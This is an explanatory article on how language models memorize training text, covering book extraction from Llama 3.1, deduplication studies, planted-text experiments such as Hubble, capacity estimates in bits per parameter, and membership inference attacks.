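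Their prompt was "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few tokens of chapter one. The software generated 50 tokens at a time using beam search, which kept eight continuations at each step and always gives the same result with the same settings. It added each piece to the prompt and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, so after a while the model was continuing only its own output. The researchers' only help was to have the software insert the next chapter's heading when the model began to end its output at the end of a chapter.

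The model produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means the word sequences are identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, though the model occasionally skipped a single-line paragraph. The researchers call this book an extreme case, unlike most of the others they tested.

### A census of four books

The 0.1% threshold is cautious, so coverage measured with it leaves out text that the model has memorized less strongly. In their July 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues lower the threshold as far as the evidence allows. They call the method a census because it scores every window of one book instead of a sample. For each of four books in Books3, they chose as a control a book by the same author that came out after Llama 3.1's training. In two of the pairs, both books belong to the same series.

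The threshold for each book is the highest score of any window in the control, rounded up to the next power of ten. Before setting the threshold, the researchers removed quotations of older text from the control. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen.

The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A suffix of 50 tokens reaches the lower threshold if its tokens have an average probability of 29%, and the higher one if the average is 38%. The model never predicted any 50 tokens of the authors' new prose that well. The threshold for Wikipedia was about 10⁻⁵ because encyclopedia entries are much more predictable than novels. A threshold from one kind of text therefore can't simply be used for another.

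| Book | Coverage above its own threshold | Coverage above 100,000 times that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | Almost none (one window) | |

The result for *Killer Instinct* supports the method, because the book didn't pass merely by being in the training data. Each threshold depends on a single control book, though, which is a weakness. The web has many summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, so the model may predict its names and plot better than a new novel's even where it hasn't memorized the sentences, which would make the threshold too low. But more than half of the book remains above a threshold 100,000 times higher, so a moderate error of this kind wouldn't change the conclusion much.

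### Memorized but out of reach

Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* would never appear in practice. A user making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage right at the threshold probability of 10⁻²¹.

Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a user can expect to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. Their example is 100,000 attempts per passage, which requires an average probability of about 81% per token.

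| *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Memorized | 68.5% |
| Extractable within 100,000 attempts, allowing up to five edits | 18.7% |
| Extractable within 100,000 attempts, exact copies only | 12.3% |

The two smaller figures apply to random sampling with 50-token prefixes. A longer prefix can make much more of a book extractable, as it did for *Beloved*, and beam search can find some passages that random sampling would need thousands of attempts to produce. Another procedure might therefore extract some of the 68.5% that this one can't. The 68.5% figure is the starting point for judging whether the model contains the novel, and the lower figures are the starting point for judging what users could get out of it.

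### From one book to others

The census gives an exact count for one book, one model and one procedure. It can't be used to estimate how much a model memorized of any other book, even one by the same author. The 200-book study included several books by Coates, and Llama 3.1 70B memorized much more of some than of others.

The four books are an even weaker basis for an estimate of the whole corpus, because the researchers didn't choose them at random. The 100 random books in the earlier study are a better basis, but 100 is a small sample when only a few books are memorized almost whole. Even if none of the 100 had been memorized that fully, up to 3% of Books3, or nearly 6,000 books, could still be. Identifying them would require testing books one by one.

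## Training experiments on repeated and deduplicated text

Tests on finished models show that repeated passages are memorized more often, but they can't show that repetition is the cause, because repeated text also tends to differ in kind from other text. A software licence, for example, appears thousands of times and is formulaic, so a model might complete it well because of the repetition or because the wording is predictable. A training experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher controls which texts are in the training data and how often they appear. If the researcher randomly chooses which of two similar passages to include 64 times and which to leave out, a consistent difference in how well the model predicts them must come from the training.

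### Removing the duplicates

Deduplication means removing repeated text from a corpus before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues worked mainly with C4, a public corpus of about 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed many duplicates, but one 61-word passage of wedding advertising still occurred 61,036 times.

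Lee and colleagues built two tools. The first finds every run of at least 50 tokens that two documents share exactly, and cuts it from one of them. About 7% of C4's tokens lay in such runs. The second removes near-duplicate documents. It uses MinHash to find documents with similar sets of five-token sequences without comparing every pair in full. It then checks the likely matches and removes the extra documents if the edit distance is under 20% of the longer one's length. This catches pages that differ only in a few filled-in fields, such as flight advertisements that name different cities. About 3% of C4's documents were near-duplicates.

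The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of C4, generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt, and measured the share of generated tokens that were part of a verbatim copy at least 50 tokens long.

| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
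| Exact 50-token repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

In the table, deduplication cuts copying by a factor of 6 to 14, depending on the tool and on when training stops. This is usually summarized as a factor of ten. Each large model was trained only once, so the difference between the two tools may be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain even a sixfold reduction.

Deduplication reduced memorization but did not eliminate it. When Lee and colleagues prompted with the first 32 tokens of passages that had duplicates in C4, the model trained on the original dataset reproduced the continuation, or something close to it, over 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated text did so much less often, but still more often than for passages that had no duplicates in C4. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the same three models in 2022, suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of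 gigabytes will miss some repeats, since there are several valid definitions of a duplicate.

### Ten copies and a thousand times the output

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested two of those models, one trained on the original text and one on text with exact repeats removed. They generated a million samples from each and counted the distinct 400-character sequences that came from the training data. The original model produced 1,427,212, which is 21 times the deduplicated model's 68,090. Lee and colleagues' token counts for the same pair of training sets give a factor of 14 or 9. Counting distinct sequences instead of tokens may not fully explain the difference, because the two teams also generated samples of different lengths.

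Kandpal and colleagues also measured how often models trained on web text generate a sequence unprompted, depending on how many copies of it the training data contains. The models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence with one. If frequency in the output were proportional to the number of copies, they would generate it only ten times as often. Kandpal and colleagues had no explanation. Part of the reason may be that extra copies make the model more likely to write both the text that leads into the passage and the passage itself, so the product of the two probabilities rises faster than either.

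This second result is a correlation, because Kandpal and colleagues used the duplicates already in the corpus. A sequence with ten exact copies probably also has more near-duplicates than a sequence with one, and the researchers did not count those.

### Copies with a few words changed

Researchers call such altered copies fuzzy duplicates. A writer can hide a unique, made-up string many times in a web page and later test whether a new model was trained on it. Deduplication would delete the repeats, so in *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tried changing a few tokens in each copy.

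They wrote 100 strings of 100 tokens each with a language model and inserted them in 100 public-domain books. Each string went into its book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then trained an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books for one pass. To test whether it had memorized the original strings, they compared its predictions for them with its predictions for 100 similar strings it had not been trained on. The score is the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen original string above a randomly chosen comparison string. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

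With ten exact copies the AUC was 0.90, and with a single copy it was 0.59.

| Tokens replaced in each altered copy | AUC, random positions | Longest run two versions share | AUC, evenly spaced positions | Longest run two versions share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 tokens | 0.86 | 41 tokens |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 tokens | 0.83 | 22 tokens |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 tokens | 0.65 | 6 tokens |

Four replacements hardly affect the model, but they can keep deduplication software from finding the copies. If the replacements are evenly spaced, no two versions typically share 50 tokens in a row, so the usual exact-match rule removes none of them. If the positions are random, the rule would still catch some pairs with four replacements, but generally not with eight.

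A larger follow-up, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), measured how much an altered copy of a passage adds to memorization, as a fraction of what an exact copy adds. Across four small models, the fraction was 0.60 to 0.65 when 10 of the copy's 100 tokens were replaced, and still 0.13 to 0.19 when half were. Paraphrases scored 0.13 to 0.34, lower than their closeness in meaning would suggest, while copies with 15 tokens replaced at random scored 0.43, even though random replacement garbles the meaning. So these models mostly retained the particular words. This might not hold for larger models, since the four tested had at most a few billion parameters and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites work arguing that larger models treat more documents as duplicates of each other.

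Fuzzy duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which near-duplicate documents had already been removed. They took 100 sequences that each occur there about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the corpus for altered copies. Scaled up to the full corpus, their count came to about 4,000 further copies of each sequence within 14 edits. If each counted as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they would equal 2,400 exact copies, though nobody has checked that the rate holds for so many. Deduplication by exact match would miss many of them. About 2,500 copies within 20 edits remained after the removal of all text that shared a 50-token run with the sequence. Some of these copies are ordinary template text, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes. The figures describe heavily repeated sequences, and a passage picked at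 random would have far fewer fuzzy duplicates.

This makes it harder to interpret studies that sort passages by how often they occur in The Pile. The 2024 paper found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences it sampled from The Pile had at least one fuzzy duplicate that differed by no more than four replacements. For 10% of them, the fuzzy duplicates outnumbered the exact copies. A passage listed as occurring 32 times may in effect have occurred 50 or 60 times, so curves drawn from such data probably overstate how much each exact copy adds to memorization.

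### Hubble

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by planting texts in the training data. The team trained open models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model has a standard version and a version trained on the same kind of data plus planted passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions. The team randomly chose whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and first removed matching documents from the corpus so that these counts would be accurate. The planted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

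Texts assigned zero copies make unusually good controls. They come from the same sources as the planted texts and, unlike Wikipedia entries chosen by date, were left out of the training data only by chance. The next table gives the AUC for distinguishing planted texts from these controls by how well the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, predicts each text.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Benchmark questions (MMLU) |
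|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This test detects almost no trace of a single copy. *Position* (2026), a paper urging more research on what happens during training, likewise concludes from the causal experiments that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition, and that apparent cases after one exposure are often templates the model has pieced together. But in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, planting a question once together with its answer raised accuracy on several benchmarks.

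The main finding is that, with the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the experiment can't establish exact proportionality because the copy counts rise in steps of four while the corpus grows by a factor of five, so no two settings have the same relative frequency. Dilution is also harder to achieve in practice. The experiment held the number of copies fixed as the corpus grew, but a developer who scrapes five times as much of the web will also collect more copies of any text that is repeated across it.

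Hubble also offers evidence on why models memorize popular books. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from frequently and rarely downloaded books into the training data equally often. The 1-billion-parameter models memorized both about equally, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized the popular ones only slightly more. If this holds for modern bestsellers, models memorize so much of a famous novel mainly because the training data contains many copies and quotations of it, and much less because the data contains a lot of text about it.

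The results also depend on the test. When Wikipedia passages were planted four times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus predicted them measurably better than the controls, but a test that required verbatim reproduction found no difference until 16 copies. A model can also retain the content of a text without its wording. Wei and colleagues trained other models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name, the larger of these models recovered private details better than the model that had seen exact copies, at least when there were many of them. Removing duplicate wording from the training data would therefore not have kept those details private.

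### What copy counts leave out

By 2026 researchers were using planted text to study what affects memorization besides the number of copies. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) varied the training task in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, including 33,720 excerpts from old books that each appeared between 1 and 128 times. One model learned from left to right, as usual. For the other, the researchers cut many documents into three parts and moved the middle part to the end, a common technique for teaching a model to fill gaps in text or code.

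Each model was given 100 tokens of context from ten places in every excerpt, and the next 32 tokens counted as extractable if the model gave them a probability of at least 0.1%. Of about 337,000 places tested, 3,279 were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the gap-filling model. For the ordinary model, each further copy of an excerpt in the training data increased extraction by less. For the gap-filling model, extraction started slowly but rose steadily, and at 128 copies it was higher than for the ordinary model. Both models were trained on the same excerpts equally often, but for the gap-filling model each excerpt was cut in a different place every time.

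These rates are much lower than Hubble's. Even if all 3,279 places lay in the excerpts with 128 copies, the ordinary model would have passed at only 12% of the places in that group. In Hubble, 64 copies were enough to tell planted text from unseen text almost without error. The models differ in size and training, which makes the comparison imperfect, but detecting that a model has seen a text takes far fewer copies than extracting it. Von Arx and Dieudonné also found much more memorization when they tested from the beginnings of excerpts than from random places, which fits the earlier results of Xu and colleagues.

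In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) planted secrets in fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples that developers use to adapt a trained model to a task. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to classify bank customers' questions. In 64 of the examples, they added an invented customer name and a four-digit code, which the model had to repeat in its answer. In some runs the question also contained the code, and in others they blacked it out. After training, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. Random ranking would put the correct code at about 5,000th on average.

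The median secret ranked first after 16 copies when the code in the question had been blacked out during training. When the code had been visible, the median secret still ranked no higher than about 4,350th after 64 copies, even though the model had produced the right code in its training answers all along. It had learned to copy the code from the question, so it could answer correctly without storing it. When the team put a different code in the question, the model copied that one every time. An auditor could therefore conclude either that a model memorizes nothing or that it does memorize, depending on whether the planted codes were visible in the training questions.

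Timing also had a large effect. The next table shows the median rank of codes planted eight times, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale. The learning rate controls how much each training step adjusts the weights.

| When the eight copies appeared | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling towards the end |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | about 780th | about 23rd |
| Last fifth of training | 1st | about 4,000th |

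Hubble's models did not retain text planted only in the first quarter of training and retained more than usual of text planted only in the last quarter, so Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive data early in training. The OpenAI results show that following this advice in fine-tuning can increase memorization, because sensitive data is safer at the end if the last steps barely change the weights.

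The two projects' results also differ on whether planted texts affect each other. Codes planted four times had a median rank of about 970 when all the secrets had four copies, but ranked first when other secrets in the same run had more copies. Hubble tested for such interference by training separate models on only the copyright, privacy or benchmark texts, and found hardly any. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount and similarity of the planted material. Hubble's was a tiny and varied part of the corpus, whereas 64 secrets with 64 copies each would fill 41% of the 10,003 banking examples. Those secrets also all require the same kind of answer, so a model can get better at that kind of task in general.

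None of these experiments shows how many copies of a text it takes for a commercial model to memorize it. The largest model that any of the teams trained from scratch has 8 billion parameters, and the largest corpus has 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Larger models need fewer copies, but larger corpora dilute them, so the two differences have opposite effects on memorization. Because training is so expensive, the teams ran most settings of the large models only once. Planted text is also more regular than naturally repeated text. Hubble's passages always appeared whole, with a marker on either side, while quotations from a real novel appear inside reviews and essays and can break off anywhere.

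### One model, two memorization rates

Deduplication affects published estimates of memorization even when the experiment is not about deduplication. It changes what the model memorizes and which passages a tester draws from the corpus. Whether a passage counts as training data also depends on the definition of a duplicate.

The effect on the sample is easy to overlook. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 distinct passages, some of them repeated many times, and a tester knows how many of the 10,000 the model reproduces.

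| Copies of each passage | Distinct passages | Occurrences in the corpus | Distinct passages reproduced | Occurrences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 900 | 9,000 | 18 | 180 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 28,000 | 67 | 4,189 |
| Memorization rate | | | 0.67% | 15.0% |

Both rates are correct for the same model. A tester who samples random places in the raw corpus gets 15%, because a passage with 100 copies is 100 times as likely to be drawn as a passage that appears once. If the tester first removes duplicates from the list of passages to test, the rate is 0.67%. The lower rate is the share of different passages the model can reproduce, and the higher rate is the share of all the text it trained on, counting every copy.

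Now suppose the developer trains a new model on one copy of each passage, and it reproduces 10 of the 10,000. When each model is tested on its own training data, the old one reproduces 15% of the passages and the new one 0.1%, which looks like a 150-fold improvement. On the same list of distinct passages, the number reproduced falls from 67 to 10, which is less than a sevenfold improvement, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from the change of sample. To measure how deduplication affected the model, the developer has to test both models on the same passages.

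The overall rate in the Comma test was 2.15%. If its prompts were drawn at random from the corpus, we can correct for repetition by weighting each prompt by one divided by its number of copies. The 26 prompts with ten or more copies then count as at most 2.6 prompts, and the rate per distinct passage falls to about 1%.

Whether a passage counts as seen can be just as uncertain. News sites often run the same agency story with a different first line. If a developer keeps one site's version in the training data and deletes another's, the model may well complete the deleted version. Whether that counts as memorization depends on whether the search of the training data allows for small differences.

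Claims about text seen only once depend on a similar choice, the length of the passage searched for. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* examined 1,767 outputs that Comma generated without a prompt, each containing a copied run of at least 50 tokens. The whole run occurred exactly once in the training data for 50% of the runs, but the first 50 tokens occurred exactly once for only 18%. A long run may occur once as a whole and still consist of sentences that occur hundreds of times in the training data.

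## Measures based on prediction instead of reproduction

Hubble showed that a model can predict a training text better than unseen text before it can reproduce the training text, so tests that require reproduction miss an early stage of memorization. Other measures don't require the model to generate text. They compare the probability that the model gives a text with the lower probability it would give if it had never trained on that text. Nobody can observe the second probability for a model that already exists, so the measures differ mainly in how they estimate it.

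### Memorization as bits saved

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With an ideal code, a text of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50% costs one bit and a token with a probability of 12.5% costs three. Morris and colleagues define memorization as the bits a model saves on a text beyond what general knowledge of the language would save. A second model, the reference, stands in for that general knowledge:

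unintended memorization = (bits with the reference model) − (bits with the tested model), or zero if that is negative

If the reference model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 12.5%, encoding the passage takes 150 bits. If the tested model gives each token 50%, encoding takes 50 bits, so the model has memorized 100 bits, or two thirds of the passage. Yet random sampling from the model would produce this passage only about once in a quadrillion attempts, so an extraction test that relies on sampling would almost certainly miss it.

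The estimate depends on the reference. A weaker reference that gives each token 6.25% would raise it from 100 bits to 150, and a stronger one that gives each token 25% would lower it to 50. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on much more text of the same kind. That is a sensible choice, but the estimate will be too low if the reference has also memorized some of the tested passages. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) note in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that nobody knows the right reference for natural text. A model may also give a passage a higher probability than the reference does simply because it is better at the language. As *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) points out, a higher probability is therefore not by itself a measure of unintended memorization.

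### Filling a model with random strings

Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by training models on text with no general patterns to learn. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens carries 704. No model can predict an unseen string better than chance, so any reduction below 704 bits on a training string must come from the model having stored part of it.

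They trained small GPT-style models, none with more than about 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The number of bits a model stored rose with the size of the set until it levelled off at the model's capacity, which grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, and the paper gives 3.6 as a round figure. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits in each number hold no information about the training data.

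Models trained on real web text memorized small training sets much as they had memorized random strings. Once the data exceeded their capacity, unintended memorization fell and the models became better at predicting unseen text. This happened because a model with limited capacity gains more from storing patterns that many texts share. Using 1,000 bits of capacity to store one passage saves at most 1,000 bits, while using them to store a pattern in English that saves one bit in each of a million passages saves a million bits. The measure counts these million bits as generalization because the reference model saves them too.

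This fall is an average, and some passages are exceptions. In one model trained on more text than it could store, nearly all of the 20 most memorized passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English training data. One Japanese passage was a single example among about 260,000, and the model reproduced all of it when given one token.

A model can generalize before it has used all its capacity to memorize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on division in modular arithmetic. Some of the models learned the general rule straight away, although they had enough capacity to memorize every training example. Song and Ye suggest that these models could learn the rule faster than they could memorize the examples.

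### Why a tiny average leaves room for whole books

The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this gives:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens = about 0.002 bits per token

If ordinary prose takes about 4 bits per token to store, the whole corpus would take 7.5 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The model can therefore hold only a very small part of its training data word for word.

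But the average doesn't limit how much of any one text a model can memorize. At 4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 50 kilobytes, which is one part in 72,000 of the capacity. Storing the entire novel would raise the average by less than 0.00000003 bits per token. Even the 72,000 such novels that would fill the capacity would make up only 0.05% of the corpus. The model could not store that many, because the same weights also have to hold grammar, facts and everything else it has learned. The average is therefore consistent with the finding that Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*.

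### How far the capacity figure can be stretched

This calculation applies a constant measured on models with at most 20 million parameters to a model 400 times larger. Other experiments give different constants. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of fact the models stored. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports their result as 2 bits per parameter when the models saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Tan and colleagues repeated the random-string experiment on a pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters, both by retraining all its weights and by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model.

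| What the model stored | Set-up | Bits per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Trained from scratch, 16-bit | 3.51 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random strings | Trained from scratch, 32-bit | 3.83 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random strings | All weights retrained, 16,000 steps | 3.04 | Tan and colleagues |
| Random strings | All weights retrained, 256,000 steps | 3.95 | Tan and colleagues |
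| Random strings | Adapters, 256,000 steps | 2.0 to 3.4 | Tan and colleagues |
| Random labels for short inputs | Trained from scratch | 0.785 | Song and Ye |
| Facts in invented biographies | 100 exposures | 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Facts in invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |

Longer training raised every capacity estimate that Tan and colleagues made, though by less each time, so a short run underestimates capacity. Details of the set-up can matter even more. An adapter on an untrained model stored 0.71 bits per parameter, but the same adapter stored 3.23 when training could also adjust a single number that scales the model's outputs.

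How a model is built and compressed also affects how much it can store. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that shrinking each parameter to 4 bits cuts capacity for facts to about 0.7 bits per parameter. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With 32 experts, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3, although 8.8% of the parameters were active at a time. The total number of parameters is therefore a better guide to storage than the number in use.

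Basareh and colleagues question whether capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, tuning the training settings carefully and showing the model each fact up to 40,000 times. For up to about 50,000 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But this finding doesn't count the parameters in the embedding table, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. With the table included, the number of parameters grows about as fast as the information in the facts, so the result may be compatible with a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

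Across the range in the table, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold between 0.8 and 4 gigabytes. At either end of that range, it could store thousands of novels but only a tiny share of the corpus. The capacity figure is reliable enough to support these two conclusions, but far too rough to determine how much of its capacity a particular model uses to store copies.

### Training with and without the text

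Counterfactual memorization compares two training runs, so it doesn't need a stand-in for general knowledge. It is the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well it predicts the text after training on the same data with that text removed.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter version, contextual memorization. They measure prediction by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. Without the text in its training data, a model's loss on it first falls, as the model learns the language, and later rises, as the model starts to memorize other texts. Contextual memorization begins only when training on the text brings the loss below the lowest value that the other model ever reached. An invented example shows the difference:

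| | After 5 passes through the data | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when trained on the text | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Loss when trained without it | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Lowest loss without it, at any point (pass 7) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual memorization | (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 1.5 = 20% | (1.6 − 0.4) ÷ 1.6 = 75% |
| Contextual memorization | 0% | (1.0 − 0.4) ÷ 1.0 = 60% |

Ghosh and colleagues applied the counterfactual and contextual measures, and a plain recall test, to the same training runs. They trained Mistral-7B on strings from an invented grammar and followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. The recall test counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below 0.2. By that test, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes, and the others after 10 and 12. The other two measures gave the opposite order, with the rarest string first. A frequent string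 in this grammar shares more of its rules with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it. The model must therefore predict it even better before these two measures count it as memorized.

The measures also moved in opposite directions as the training set grew. The share of repeated strings that passed the recall test rose, while contextual and counterfactual memorization fell. Someone who relied on recall would conclude that the models were copying more, when they were mostly getting better at the language.

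These results are consistent with the evidence that repetition causes memorization. In Hubble, the number of copies of each inserted text was chosen at random, whereas in the invented grammar the frequent strings were also the easier ones. The reversed order is also based on three strings, and Ghosh and colleagues found an exception in another language. The disagreement between the measures is better supported, since it also appeared in tests on English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

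The drawback is that, in principle, every text needs its own second training run. Ghosh and colleagues reduce the need for these runs by using unseen strings of similar frequency as substitutes. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of real documents with one extra run. They used OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI has published along with its training data and their exact order. Banaei and colleagues repeated the model's final training stage of 50 billion tokens, but replaced 0.2% of the data with documents of their own. These came from pairs matched for similar length, source and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen by coin flip. The institute's own model, trained on the same data apart from the replacements, served as the twin.

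The researchers checked 4,832 of the pairs to make sure neither document had appeared earlier in training. A single exposure made each token of the inserted document about 2% more probable, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

The experiment also shows that comparison with a reference model can overstate memorization. The new model assigned higher probability than the reference model even to research papers that neither had trained on, because it had trained on similar papers. This gain was almost twice the effect of including a paper in the training data. Without the matched partners, a researcher comparing the two models would have mistaken this gain for memorization of individual papers.

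A 2% gain per token amounts to 0.032 bits, 16 times the average capacity per token in the Llama calculation. At that rate, the final stage would take up roughly 1.6 bits per parameter, which is plausible, but the 4 trillion tokens of earlier training would take up about 128 bits per parameter, so most traces of that training must fade. Banaei and colleagues observed fading even within the final stage, where documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their initial effect.

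### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference uses such traces to judge whether a given text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues trained models on different amounts of text and measured how well a simple test based only on the loss could separate training passages from unseen ones. The test worked better when models had more capacity per training passage. Their fitted curve predicts a score of 0.95 for models with about 300 bits of capacity per 64-token passage, 0.75 at 74 bits and 0.55 at 33 bits, where guessing scores 0.5. On GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the predictions were close at both ends of this range and up to 0.09 too high in the middle. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters has about 0.12 bits per passage, so the curve predicts that the test will do no better than guessing on the average passage.

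Some published attacks appear to do much better. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.765 and 0.871 for an existing attack on the WikiMIA benchmark, and higher AUCs for its own attack. But WikiMIA separates training texts from unseen ones by date, and Banaei and colleagues cite work in which classifiers that made no use of the model outperformed the attacks on several benchmarks of this kind. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares passages that a model had already processed with passages scheduled for later in the same training run. Current attacks had limited success on this benchmark.

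Stronger attacks train their own reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They attacked each target using 128 reference models trained on random halves of the same pool of text. After one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC was at most 0.699, and 0.553 for the largest model. It reached 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model, but only after ten passes. The Llama model trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for these models, so the attack would probably do worse on it.

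The OLMo experiment gives the attacker a better reference than anyone would have in practice, and shows how much that helps.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of the standard scores) | 0.566 | |
| Public version from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, the attack identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score that allows for noise in each document raised this to 8.8%. If only 0.2% of the documents checked were in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged by the basic score would be false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds a similar problem with the attack that Hayes and colleagues used. That attack's scores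 remain useful for ranking examples, but a much smaller share of the examples it flags are from the training data when training examples are rare among those tested.

Some texts are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the attack identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of research papers. The detection rate rose with repetition, from 6% for papers inserted once to 14% for those inserted twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight, though these rates are rough because most levels had only about 100 pairs. Fine-tuning data is even easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for small GPT-2 models whose weights had all been fine-tuned on the tested data.

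Collections are easier to detect than single documents because individual errors average out. With the twin as reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been in training. But averaging does not remove the errors caused by poor matching. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been in the model's training data, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

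### Detection without extraction

None of these measures shows that anyone could extract the text from the model. The average effect in the OLMo experiment makes a 50-token passage about three times as probable. A passage that the model would otherwise have generated once in a quadrillion attempts would then appear about three times in a quadrillion.

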